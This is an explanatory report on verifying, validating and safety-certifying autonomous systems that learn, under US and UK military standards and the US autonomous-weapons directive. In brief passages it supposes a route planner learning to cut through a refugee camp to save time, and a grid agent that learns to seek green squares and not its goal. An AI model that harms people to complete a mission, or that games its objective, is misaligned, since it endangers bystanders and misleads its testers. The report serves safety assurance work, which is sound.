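# Verification and validation of autonomous systems that learn, under military and civilian safety standards

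## What verification and validation mean, and what learning changes

Engineers verify and validate a system before other people depend on it. Verification means checking that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need when they use it as intended in its real environment. A system can pass one and fail the other, because the requirements may be incomplete or wrong.

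Armed forces do both checks as part of a broader practice called test and evaluation. They measure a system's performance in trials, then judge what the results mean for its use. In the United States, developmental testing runs alongside design, and operational testing follows, with the service members who will operate the system. Testers have had decades to develop methods for hardware. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) report in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that fewer methods exist for software, and fewer still for software that learns. A learning-enabled system has at least one function that came from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

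A hypothetical case in the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, shows how verification and validation differ. An air-sampling device uses machine learning to recognise chemical agents. The contract rewards a high probability of detection, so the developer trains the model with a heavy penalty for missed attacks. The model then misses very little but raises more false alarms, possibly so many that no unit can use the device on a mission. To take invented numbers, if the device samples the air every minute and one clean sample in a hundred sets it off, troops will put on masks about fourteen times a day and soon stop bothering. The device passes verification because the requirement mentioned only detection, but it fails validation. The opposite mistake is just as easy to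 make. Another of the department's examples is a terrorism predictor that is right 99.99999 per cent of the time but useless, because it always answers "no attack".

For the Department of Defense, verifying a trained model means checking whether it performs its task reasonably well on data that its developers kept out of training, and validating it means checking whether that performance is good enough for the mission and the place. Verifying the data means checking whether the labels are correct and the examples are plentiful and free of tampering, and validating the data means checking whether the examples cover the conditions expected in the mission. Machine-learning engineers call the data they use to tune a model during training the "validation set", but a good score on a validation set is not validation in the engineering sense. As of February 2025 the department required verification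 and validation of learned models but had no published procedures for them.

### A supply vehicle and a delivery van

An uncrewed army vehicle might carry water and ammunition from a depot to forward positions. Its cameras feed a neural network that engineers trained on labelled pictures. The network lists the people in view, with a position and a confidence score for each. A separate braking controller, which programmers wrote as explicit rules, stops the vehicle when the list includes a person within a set distance. A civilian driverless delivery van on city streets could use the same kinds of neural network and controller.

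*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses nearly the same pairing as its example and lists some of the things that can make it fail, such as a pedestrian's size or clothing, the light, and the weather. Designers could instead train one network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Ellis and colleagues set that approach aside, partly because separate components make it clear which one is responsible for what, and partly because industry and government more commonly build vehicles with separate components.

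The supply vehicle carries no weapon, so it is not an autonomous weapon system under the US definition, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still subject to MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety.

Both vehicles need an operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds, other users) in which an automated system is meant to work. The van's might be the streets of one city, in daylight, without snow, at speeds below 50 kilometres an hour. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) find the idea useful for cars because roads are relatively structured, and they want a version that would work in less structured places. The supply vehicle's domain is much less obvious, because an enemy has good reason to push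 the vehicle outside any conditions its designers state.

The military vehicle is also subject to rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority that set out when, where and against whom troops may use force. These rules can matter even for an unarmed truck. Someone standing in the road may be a lost child or the start of an ambush, and a commander, rather than a programmer, should decide whether the vehicle may keep going.

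### Where the chain from requirement to test breaks

Engineers traditionally specify software, then design, code and test it. The braking controller fits this sequence well. Its requirement might be to apply full braking within a tenth of a second of any report of a person closer than twenty metres. A designer decides which module will do this and how much of the tenth of a second each step may take. A programmer writes the comparison, and a reviewer can identify the line of code that performs it. A tester tries 19.9, 20 and 20.1 metres, and if the brakes stay off at 19.9, engineers can trace the fault to that line, the design or the requirement.

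The detector's requirement is to "recognise a person", and nobody has ever written that out in full. A full version would have to cover whether a driver behind a windscreen counts, or a face on a bus-shelter poster, or a soldier under camouflage netting with one boot showing. Engineers can decide each case as it comes up, but no list of decisions will specify which arrangements of pixels are people, which is why they resorted to training. Even a rule as simple as stopping ten feet from any pedestrian involves several requirements. Leahy and colleagues split it into perceiving the pedestrian in the sensor signal, deciding what to do, and executing the manoeuvre, and they warn that a result at one of these levels does not carry over easily to the others.

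The Department of Defense is wary of comparative requirements, such as asking for a detector as good as a human. Such a requirement doesn't specify whether the detector must match the best human or the average one, or whether testers should compare peak performance, average performance, or the likelihood of performing badly. Human performance varies a good deal, and the machine's varies in a different way, so two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same results.

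*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops, called the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as persistent, with safety requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. It proposes a research agenda in which large AI models would draft candidate requirements, to be vetted by people and consistency checks. Vague requirements did less harm when a human driver was there to fill the gaps. Without one, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

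In place of a full specification, developers give the training process labelled examples and an objective function, a formula that scores how good the outputs are. These are the nearest thing the detector has to a requirement, and they can be wrong without anyone noticing. The objective function also determines how heavily to penalise missing a person relative to detecting one who isn't there. Ellis and colleagues reason that, for a commercial vehicle, a needless stop is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian, which seems plainly right for the van. But a supply vehicle that stops for every shadow on a road under fire endangers its load and perhaps the people waiting for it, so the van's weighting may not suit it.

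Reading the code helps even less. A neural network's code consists largely of instructions for multiplying matrices, and the same code could detect giraffes or people, depending on the numbers, called parameters, that training put into those matrices. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward meaning. A reviewer can read every line of code, find no error, and still not know whether the network will detect a man kneeling to tie his boot.

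Good behaviour in trials can also mislead. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to move to a goal square on a grid. If the goal square is always green, the programmer may believe that the program has learned to reach the goal when it has only learned to reach green squares, and every trial with a green goal will reinforce that mistake.

### Why more testing does not make up the difference

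More trials cannot always compensate for the missing specification and the unreadable code. In its February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. The responsible office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, uses the milder phrase "has become challenging". The guidebook's reasons are that model outputs are unpredictable in practice, that small input changes can alter them, that some models are complex and opaque, that testers would have to search spaces with very many dimensions, and that outputs depend in complicated ways on the training data. Frequent changes to the system make all these problems worse.

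The detector's inputs vary along too many dimensions to test every combination. If ten factors affect whether it finds a person (such as distance, posture, clothing, sun angle, rain and dust) and each has ten settings, there are ten billion combinations. Testing them all at one trial a second would take more than three hundred years.

Nobody flies an aircraft at every combination of speed, height and temperature either, so the number of combinations can't be the whole argument. The argument also depends on what testers can conclude about the conditions they skipped. For a system with a great many possible states, the Department of Defense regards comprehensive testing as possible only if testers can describe the envelope in which the system will operate, interpolate between test points, and extrapolate beyond them. Testers can mostly do this for an aircraft, because its behaviour changes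 smoothly and they can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. For most learned models, no theory predicts where behaviour will change abruptly. Failures can occur among ordinary conditions as well as at the edges of the envelope, so a detector that finds a walking man at thirty metres and at forty may miss him at thirty-five.

Ordinary software can also change its output abruptly, as the braking controller does at twenty metres. A tester can find that threshold in the code and run a trial on either side of it. The detector's jumps are harder to find because they are spread across its parameters, so testers have to search for them.

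Sensitivity to small changes also makes tests hard to repeat. Even if a tester sends the same volunteer across the same track at the same hour, the camera does not record the same pixels, because a cloud has moved or the camera has shifted slightly on its mount. The team may see a failure once and never be able to reproduce it.

For these reasons the Department of Defense wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, by different methods. A conventional test plan spreads trials across the conditions, on the assumption that behaviour is continuous between them. This may describe the average well enough, but it tends to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. To find the worst cases, testers need an adversarial search, in which they use each result to choose the next trial. Mathematical proof can help where analysts can state exactly which outputs would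 be hazardous, but a requirement such as "recognises people" is not that exact. Developers can also use runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simpler system when the learned part appears unreliable, but testers then have to test the monitor and the handover too.

Because no set of trials is sufficient on its own, developers build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The department's near equivalent is the "assurance package", which can draw on simulation, formal proof and records of how the developers worked. Topcu and colleagues stress that such an argument is useful only in its intended context and does not hold "once and for all"; a new road or a new model can invalidate it.

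### Frozen, retrained and continually learning models

Many systems described as "AI that learns" do not keep learning in service, though people often talk as if they all did. Developers may train a model once and freeze it, retrain and reissue it from time to time, or let it keep learning in use. Their choice affects how far existing test results still apply.

A frozen model's parameters stay fixed after training. The supply vehicle in its third year has the same detector that the testers examined, so their results still apply to it. However, engineers may compress or convert a model to run on a different computer, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires testers to consider how this affects performance.

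Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. For example, the van's pedestrians may put on long coats in winter, or the army may send the supply vehicle from a desert to a forest, against an enemy who has worked out what the cameras miss. Earlier test results still describe the old conditions, but they are a poor guide to performance in the new ones. Ellis and colleagues similarly warn that accuracy on a test set can overstate confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. The Department of Defense's manual therefore calls for an independent test set that developers never see and that includes examples from outside the training distribution.

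Making the test data resemble daily use does not fully solve this. The Department of Defense warns that statistically representative data may even be counterproductive for missions that depend on very rare events. Children rarely run out between parked cars on the van's route, so a representative sample of its driving would hardly test for this.

Retraining produces a different model. The Department of Defense says that performance changes every time, and that it is not generally possible to predict in what way or by how much. Even separate training runs on the same data can yield different models, because training involves chance. Suppose the van's detector has been weak on people riding scooters and the developer adds ten thousand pictures of them. The detector will probably get better at recognizing people on scooters, but it may get worse at recognizing people in wheelchairs, so the team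 has to test for both.

Earlier results are then evidence about a previous version of the system. They are still somewhat useful, because the record of past versions helps estimate how much a new one is likely to differ, and the old test cases can be reused as long as none has leaked into the new training data. Somebody still has to judge which changes require new validation. This work costs money long after delivery, because the department expects programmes to keep test teams and facilities that they might have cut back or closed after fielding a conventional system.

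A model that learns in use is a harder case, since it changes between the trial and the moment that matters, with no release at which anyone could naturally stop and repeat the tests. Two supply vehicles that passed the same trials in spring may behave differently by autumn because they drove different roads. The earlier results describe only where each of them started. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, often gets mixed up with this, but it is a way of training, and developers can freeze its product like any other. (The manual leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.)

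The Department of Defense treats two of these arrangements as one when it cites continuous retraining and additional learning and concludes that fixed test configurations are "a thing of the past". This seems too strong for a model that developers retrain and reissue, because each release stays fixed until the next one and a programme that has the resources for the trials can test it as a fixed configuration. The phrase fits a model that learns in use, for which the department wants repeated tests of worst-case as well as average performance. Leahy and colleagues would go further and have the system itself work out how far its learning has weakened or invalidated the original verification, and alert its users. The system might even rerun its own tests, although they concede that somebody would then have to verify the component that does this.

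## How military safety standards treat software that learns

The US armed forces have one general standard for system safety, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E or 882E. It binds a contractor when the contract cites it, and it covers hardware and software from design to disposal. The current edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates an amendment called Change 1. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes. Most concern civilian harm, which the standard now defines and includes among the requirements that programmes should look for. None of the listed changes alters the scales, the tables or the treatment of software. Those parts date from May 2012, a few months before neural networks transformed image recognition, and do not mention machine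 learning.

### Eight elements and a signature

In 882E, a hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event that causes death, injury, damage or environmental harm. A weapon's intended effect on its target doesn't count as a mishap. One hazard of the uncrewed supply vehicle is that it keeps driving towards a person whom its detector has missed, and the mishap would be the collision.

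The standard divides the work into eight elements. The programme manager, the government official responsible for the purchase, and the contractor first document how they will manage hazards and open a shared log. They identify hazards across the vehicle's whole life, assess the risk of each, list possible ways to reduce it, and put the chosen measures in place. Then they verify that the measures are in place and validate that they work. An official accepts whatever risk remains. The programme office keeps the log up to date while the vehicle is in service, including when its software changes, so it ought to reopen the relevant entry when a detector is retrained.

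Engineers assess a risk by combining its severity and probability. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone or leave them totally disabled, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical mishap could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day of work or do $100,000 of damage, and anything less is negligible. The catastrophic category has no upper limit, so a collision that kills one soldier and an explosion that kills fifty get the same label.

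The probability scale has five levels for live hazards, from frequent down to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Measured rates are preferable to verbal labels where a programme has them. A sixth level, eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and no amount of training, warning or protective equipment can earn it. The two scales together give a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
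|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone therefore carries at least a Medium risk unless engineers eliminate it. If the supply vehicle's team judged a fatal collision to be remote, meaning unlikely but possible during the life of one vehicle, the risk would be Serious.

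Engineers have to follow an order of preference when choosing how to reduce a risk. The best option is a design that removes the hazard, such as a fenced track that nobody can walk on. The next options, in order, are design changes that make the mishap rarer or milder (a lower top speed), devices that interrupt it (a bumper that cuts the motor on contact), warnings (a horn), and signs, training and protective gear. For catastrophic and critical hazards, teams should avoid relying on signs and training alone.

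Some risk usually remains, and the programme may not expose people, equipment or the environment to it until an official with the right authority has formally accepted it. Other department instructions specify who that official is. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the vehicle's future users must also agree. The vehicle may need one acceptance before its first trial with volunteers and another before it goes to a unit. The standard sets no upper limit on the risk that may be accepted, since it defines acceptable risk as whatever the authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. A supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) lets the commander of the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test organisation, accept High risks there without outside coordination, provided that higher headquarters are notified within five working days.

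### A separate path for software

Engineers can estimate the probability that a brake pipe will burst from records of past failures. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data, since most software is specific to its application. For software, 882E instead uses the degree of control, meaning how much the software can do to hazardous hardware before anyone or anything else can intervene.

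*MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) breaks the procedure into four steps. Engineers start with a hazard whose severity they have already assessed, put the software into one of five control categories, and look up a criticality index. They then carry out the tasks for that index or record the consequences of not doing so.

Software is autonomous (category 1) if it controls hazardous hardware and no safeguard can be relied on to intervene. It is semi-autonomous (category 2) if an independent safety mechanism has time to act, or if the software shows an operator information that demands an immediate response. Redundant fault-tolerant software (category 3) issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and there are several independent protections for each hazardous condition. Influential software (category 4) informs an operator who does not need to act on the information to prevent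 a mishap, and category 5 software has no safety impact. These names can mislead because they don't depend on whether the software uses AI. Hand-written code that fires an airbag would be "autonomous", since nobody could intervene in time.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Index 1 | Index 1 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Index 1 | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 |
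| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Index 2 | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
| 4 Influential | Index 3 | Index 4 | Index 4 | Index 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 | Index 5 |

The index in this table determines the level of rigour, meaning the amount of analysis and testing the software needs. It does not measure risk, although the table resembles the risk matrix. Index 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety-specific testing. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further.

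If a team leaves the tasks for index 1 unfinished, it must record the software's contribution as a High risk. Unfinished tasks count as a Serious risk at index 2, Medium at index 3 and Low at index 4. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk, and document that decision.

### Classifying the supply vehicle's person detector

The severity is easy to settle. A loaded truck can kill a person even at walking pace, so the hazard is catastrophic.

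The detector belongs in control category 1, although it only passes a list of people to the braking controller and doesn't operate the brakes itself. Category 4 is for information that an operator uses, but here the controller acts on the list without an operator. The controller isn't an independent safeguard either, since its only information about people comes from the detector. A remote operator watching the video might spot someone the detector has missed, but can't be relied on to stop the vehicle in time, because at 30 kilometres an hour it covers twenty metres in 2.4 seconds, and an enemy may be jamming the link. Category 1 combined with catastrophic severity gives index 1.

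If the designers add a laser scanner that stops the vehicle for any solid object ahead, whatever the cameras report, and it leaves enough time to stop, the detector moves to category 2. For a catastrophic hazard, however, the index is still 1. Index 2 would require category 3, which calls for redundant protection and a "control entity" to complete each command. The definitions in 882E don't include that term. In the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a control entity can be a human or software, so two careful assessors could disagree about whether a software monitor is enough.

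At index 1 the team has to do all four analyses and the testing. When engineers analyse the requirements, they can check that the detection distance suits the braking distance, that someone has considered people lying down, and that there is a stated limit on missed detections, but they can't check whether the requirement to recognise a person is complete.

Analysing the architecture is probably the most useful. It shows engineers, even if they don't understand the network, that a single missed detection can lead directly to a collision, which is a strong reason to fit the laser scanner.

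Design analysis is less useful. In ordinary software, a reviewer can see from the design how each module will meet its requirement. The closest equivalent in a neural network is the choice of layers, objective function and training data. Reviewers can catch serious mistakes in these choices, such as using a civilian van's penalty weights in an army truck, or a training set with no kneeling soldiers. But they can't conclude from a sensible design that the network's detections will be correct. The tasks for index 1 also don't mention training data.

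Code analysis yields the least. It can find faults that could kill someone, such as a program that swaps the image's red and blue channels or passes the network an old frame. But it won't reveal which people the network fails to detect, because that depends on the parameters. 882E defines software to include "computer data" as well as instructions, so arguably the parameters are part of the software and an analysis that omits them is incomplete.

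The standard calls for in-depth, safety-focused testing. For the detector, this might mean tests with people who are crawling, carrying loads, or half hidden by smoke. The table of tasks doesn't specify a number of trials or a maximum acceptable miss rate.

So a team could complete every task for index 1 and still know little about the failure that matters most. The Department of Defense expects the tasks to increase confidence that software will "perform as specified", which assumes that a specification exists. According to Smith's summary, if a design doesn't provide enough evidence that software meets its safety requirements, somebody must assess the risk from the inadequately verified causes. Rather than just completing the tasks, a conscientious team could analyse the code, report that the analysis reveals nothing about people the software fails to detect, and refer the remaining risk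 to the official who decides whether to accept it.

The reason for avoiding probabilities also applies less well to a detector than to ordinary code. Testers can measure how often the detector misses people in a set of pictures, although that rate holds only for conditions like those in the pictures.

The classification suits learned software better than the tasks do, because it depends on how much harm the detector could do, regardless of how it works. Developers can move the detector out of the top index only by giving the vehicle other ways to avoid hitting people, which is a good incentive when nobody can inspect the detector itself.

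### What US guidance adds, and the successor that has not appeared

The Department of Defense has so far added guidance to 882E without rewriting its tables. The 2021 guide for unmanned systems, which updated one from 2007, contains 36 precepts: nine for managing a programme, twelve for operating the system and fifteen for designing it. The department believes autonomy raises safety problems that its other guidance doesn't cover, including the consequences of self-learning, unpredictable behaviour in tightly coupled systems, and AI systems that cause unintended harm to complete their missions. For example, a supply vehicle's route planner might learn to save time by cutting through a refugee camp.

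The precepts are recommendations. A programme that departs from one should document its engineering reasons, and the official who accepts risk should review and approve any risk the departure adds. The guide discusses safe machine learning and ways of bounding autonomous functions, but it sets no requirements for testing them and does not change Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. It supplements the tasks in 882E rather than replacing them, so the detector still needs a code analysis.

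Safety engineers have been asking for more specific guidance on software that learns. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards reported in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (2021) that the Navy's weapon safety organisation was looking into policy and guidelines for machine-learning functions. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, Devoid and Middendorf accept that the existing processes are robust for general risk but argue that AI components need a specialised one.

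A working group was chartered in September 2021 to recommend whether to revise 882E, cancel it, or adopt a standard from outside government, which is the preferred option under US law where practical. According to Hales, the group identified 31 outside candidates and found only one, from the engineering society SAE International, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to hazards.

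DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, told an industry conference that a technical team had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The two officials did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern AI. If the department decides to keep the standard, the Air Force will prepare a new version, 882F, in increments and then consider an 882G. The Pentagon's digital and AI office is part of the working group. In May 2026 the Air Force supplement still cited 882E with Change 1. No text of 882F has become public, so it is not yet possible to tell what it will require of learned software.

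### The British safety case

Like other employers in the United Kingdom, the Ministry of Defence owes a legal duty of care to its staff and the public. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), also known as Defence Standard 00-056 or 00-56, sets out what contractors must do to help it meet that duty. The standard is narrower than 882E. It deals with risk to life and health, and covers unreliable equipment or environmental damage only where these could harm people.

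The ministry's policy is to make every identified risk to life tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. For a risk in the middle range, teams follow good practice and then keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that laser scanners for two hundred supply vehicles cost £1 million in total. The ministry would find it hard to refuse them if engineers expected them to prevent two deaths over the life of the fleet, but it could refuse and still meet its duty if they expected them to prevent only one sprained ankle. Contractors must also reduce risks, but only designated "accountable persons" may judge that a risk is low enough.

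The accountable person usually bases this judgement on a safety case. For the supply vehicle, the case might begin with the claim that the risk of hitting someone on a depot road in daylight is tolerable and ALARP. The argument would be that the detector finds nearly everyone in those conditions, that the laser scanner stops the vehicle for most of the people the detector misses, and that the vehicle slows down when dust or darkness takes it outside its operational design domain. Each of these statements needs evidence, such as trial results or a failure analysis of the scanner. Code analysis belongs in the case only where it supports a claim, such as that pictures reach the network unaltered. The unit that operates the vehicle may need its own safety case if it wants to use the vehicle differently, such as at night.

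A companion standard, 00-055, covers software. The Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for munitions, lists the standard's six objectives. Suppliers must define safety requirements for the software, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones, and demonstrate that the software satisfies them. They must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including any that comes from data, and their confidence in all of this must be proportionate to the risk. The sixth objective is to address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour. The mandatory part of 882E has no equivalent objective.

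Training makes it hard to preserve a requirement's intent through successive levels of detail. The Ministry of Defence addresses this in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), its directive for defence projects that involve AI, from personnel software to autonomous vehicles. The ministry acknowledges that machine-learning teams often cannot trace a requirement to its implementation at the most detailed level. They must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the higher-level requirement. For the person detector, this would lead a reviewer to examine the training pictures, which the American task list leaves out.

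JSP 936 requires projects to keep separate data for training, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by an independent team. The data should be balanced, with extra examples of rare cases where necessary. Verification and validation must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and the team must demonstrate safe behaviour outside it. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. If the army bought a civilian delivery van's detector for its supply vehicle, it would have to identify the "military delta", the ways military conditions differ from civilian ones, and test for any fall in performance.

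The Ministry of Defence also lets teams argue that an AI component is no riskier than the person or machine it replaces. These arguments have the same problem as the comparative requirements that the US Department of Defense distrusts.

The directive also defines "assurance risk" as the possibility that the assurance process itself will fall short, for example because requirements are imprecise or behaviour is unpredictable. Under the directive, projects must not adopt AI in applications where this risk is too great, but the ministry gives no threshold.

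It is hard to know how much of this happens in practice. In its cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. The second part of JSP 936, an ethical risk toolkit, is unavailable to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of applying the first part.

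### Prescribing tasks or demanding an argument

Under MIL-STD-882E, a contractor whose software has a criticality index of 1 must complete a set of tasks for the customer, whereas under Def Stan 00-056 the contractor must give the customer a convincing safety argument and whatever evidence it needs.

Tasks are easier to buy and check because a government can write them into a contract, bidders can price them, and an inspector can see whether they were done. Contractors whose software has the same index must do the same kinds of analysis, and a weak team can't avoid them by argument. But 882E prescribes fairly little. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for defining few specific measures for each level of risk and borrows from a car standard to fill the gap.

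A worse drawback of a fixed list is that it reflects what used to expose faults in hand-written programs, so it can direct a team's effort to where faults in learned software are least likely to show. An engineer with a month to work on the person detector would learn more from auditing the training pictures than from analysing the code, but only the code analysis counts towards index 1.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) calls safety arguments flexible and cost-efficient because they leave the engineer free to do the audit. It also reports two difficulties that came up when the project behind it discussed using these arguments to certify autonomous machinery. The first is that different auditors should ideally always reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria for accepting a case are hard to find. One auditor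 might accept the supply vehicle's trials as they stand, while another asks why nobody tried the vehicle in snow. The second is that writing or auditing a case takes a high level of expertise in both safety and data science.

*Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) recounts how Britain's Ministry of Defence declared its software safety standard, 00-55, obsolete in April 2005, expecting 00-56 to provide the guidance that suppliers needed. Several attempts to produce that guidance failed, leaving suppliers with too little direction, and the obsolete standard remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry eventually decided to re-issue it for clarity and consistency. Guidance was hard to produce for software in general, and it is probably harder for software that learns, because engineers have had less time to agree on what counts as good evidence.

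The two approaches overlap in practice. British suppliers normally propose an existing civil software standard, and independent experts check the result. Many of these standards have their own levels of rigour, so the safety argument then rests on many prescribed tasks. In the United States, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes organising the evidence for defence AI around explicit "assurance claims", with evidence ranging from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. For a component like the person detector, a mixture seems sensible. A compulsory minimum that included a data audit and an independent verification set would stop weak teams from arguing their way out of basic checks, and the contractor would still have to explain why the minimum was enough for this vehicle on these roads.

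Neither country's standard specifies how much evidence is enough. For index 1 software, 882E requires "in-depth" testing, and JSP 936 requires confidence "commensurate" with the risk. Whoever signs off on the supply vehicle must still decide whether ten thousand test pictures are enough or ten million are needed.

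## Testing and approval of autonomous weapons in the United States

If the army mounts a gun on its uncrewed supply vehicle, the vehicle is still subject to MIL-STD-882E, and also to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive sets out what a weapon with autonomous functions must demonstrate in trials, and which weapons also need approval from senior officials. The current version, from January 2023, replaced the original from November 2012. The directive bans no type of weapon, as Lawfare points out, and only determines when a programme needs an extra layer of review.

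The 2023 text may already be out of date. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. The secretary of defense must by law notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Until a new version takes effect, programmes must satisfy the January 2023 text.

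### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the technology is. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank potential targets, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A specific group could be a particular column of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

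The directive does not cover the unarmed supply vehicle, because it excludes unarmed platforms, along with cyber capabilities, mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. Unarmed vehicles are excluded because the directive deals with the use of force, not because they are less dangerous. A truck that drives into a crowd can kill more people than a rifle, but those deaths would be mishaps.

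Mounting a gun on the vehicle brings it under the directive, and its classification then depends on how the gun's targets are selected. If a remote operator selects each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if the vehicle drives itself. If the gun's software selects the targets, the weapon is autonomous. If an operator can stop it, it is classified as operator-supervised, which is a type of autonomous weapon.

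If the software proposes targets and the operator approves each one after two seconds, almost without looking, the weapon is still semi-autonomous because the operator has selected the targets. The directive also requires every such weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A reviewer could object that two seconds is too short to meet this requirement, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

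The Department of Defense classifies a missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. For example, an aircrew might spot four rocket launchers on a road and fire from far away. The missile flies for five minutes before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on and searches for a target. At 60 kilometres an hour, the launchers will have moved five kilometres by then, and a bus may have taken their place. The missile is semi-autonomous if its use relies on tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected, such as firing only when the road is clear of other vehicles for ten kilometres in each direction. The same missile is an autonomous weapon if a crew sends it to circle over a district and attack any rocket launcher it finds, because the crew has selected a type of target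 rather than a specific group of targets.

Testers cannot classify the missile just by examining it, because they also need to know how crews will use it. The directive doesn't specify how likely the missile must be to find only the selected targets.

### What the trials have to show

Section 3 of the directive covers verification, validation, and test and evaluation. It applies to semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the department buys them. The weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". They must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If they cannot, they must break off or ask the operator for more input.

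Testing a weapon against an adaptive adversary requires an opposing team that watches how the weapon reacts, changes its tactics and tries again. If the weapon finds people by their body heat, the team might crawl under foil blankets on the second day and light decoy fires on the third. The directive requires testing only against realistic and practicable countermeasures, so testers need not plan for an enemy with unlimited money. Any failure rate measured in these trials depends on how inventive the opposing team was.

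The directive also requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Emergent behaviour arises when parts or systems act together, and none of them would show it alone. For example, two armed vehicles might each have software that treats a muzzle flash as enemy fire. Each passes its trials alone, but when they patrol together and one fires at an intruder, the other fires at the first vehicle. Simulations with many vehicles and mixed forces can reveal some of this behaviour. The directive prescribes no method for the analysis, which is difficult to plan because nobody has anticipated the behaviour.

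Trials of a weapon with AI must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new input data, because enemies also adapt after the trials. If they start using foil blankets, a weapon whose software takes two years to change is nearly useless, and possibly dangerous to people without blankets.

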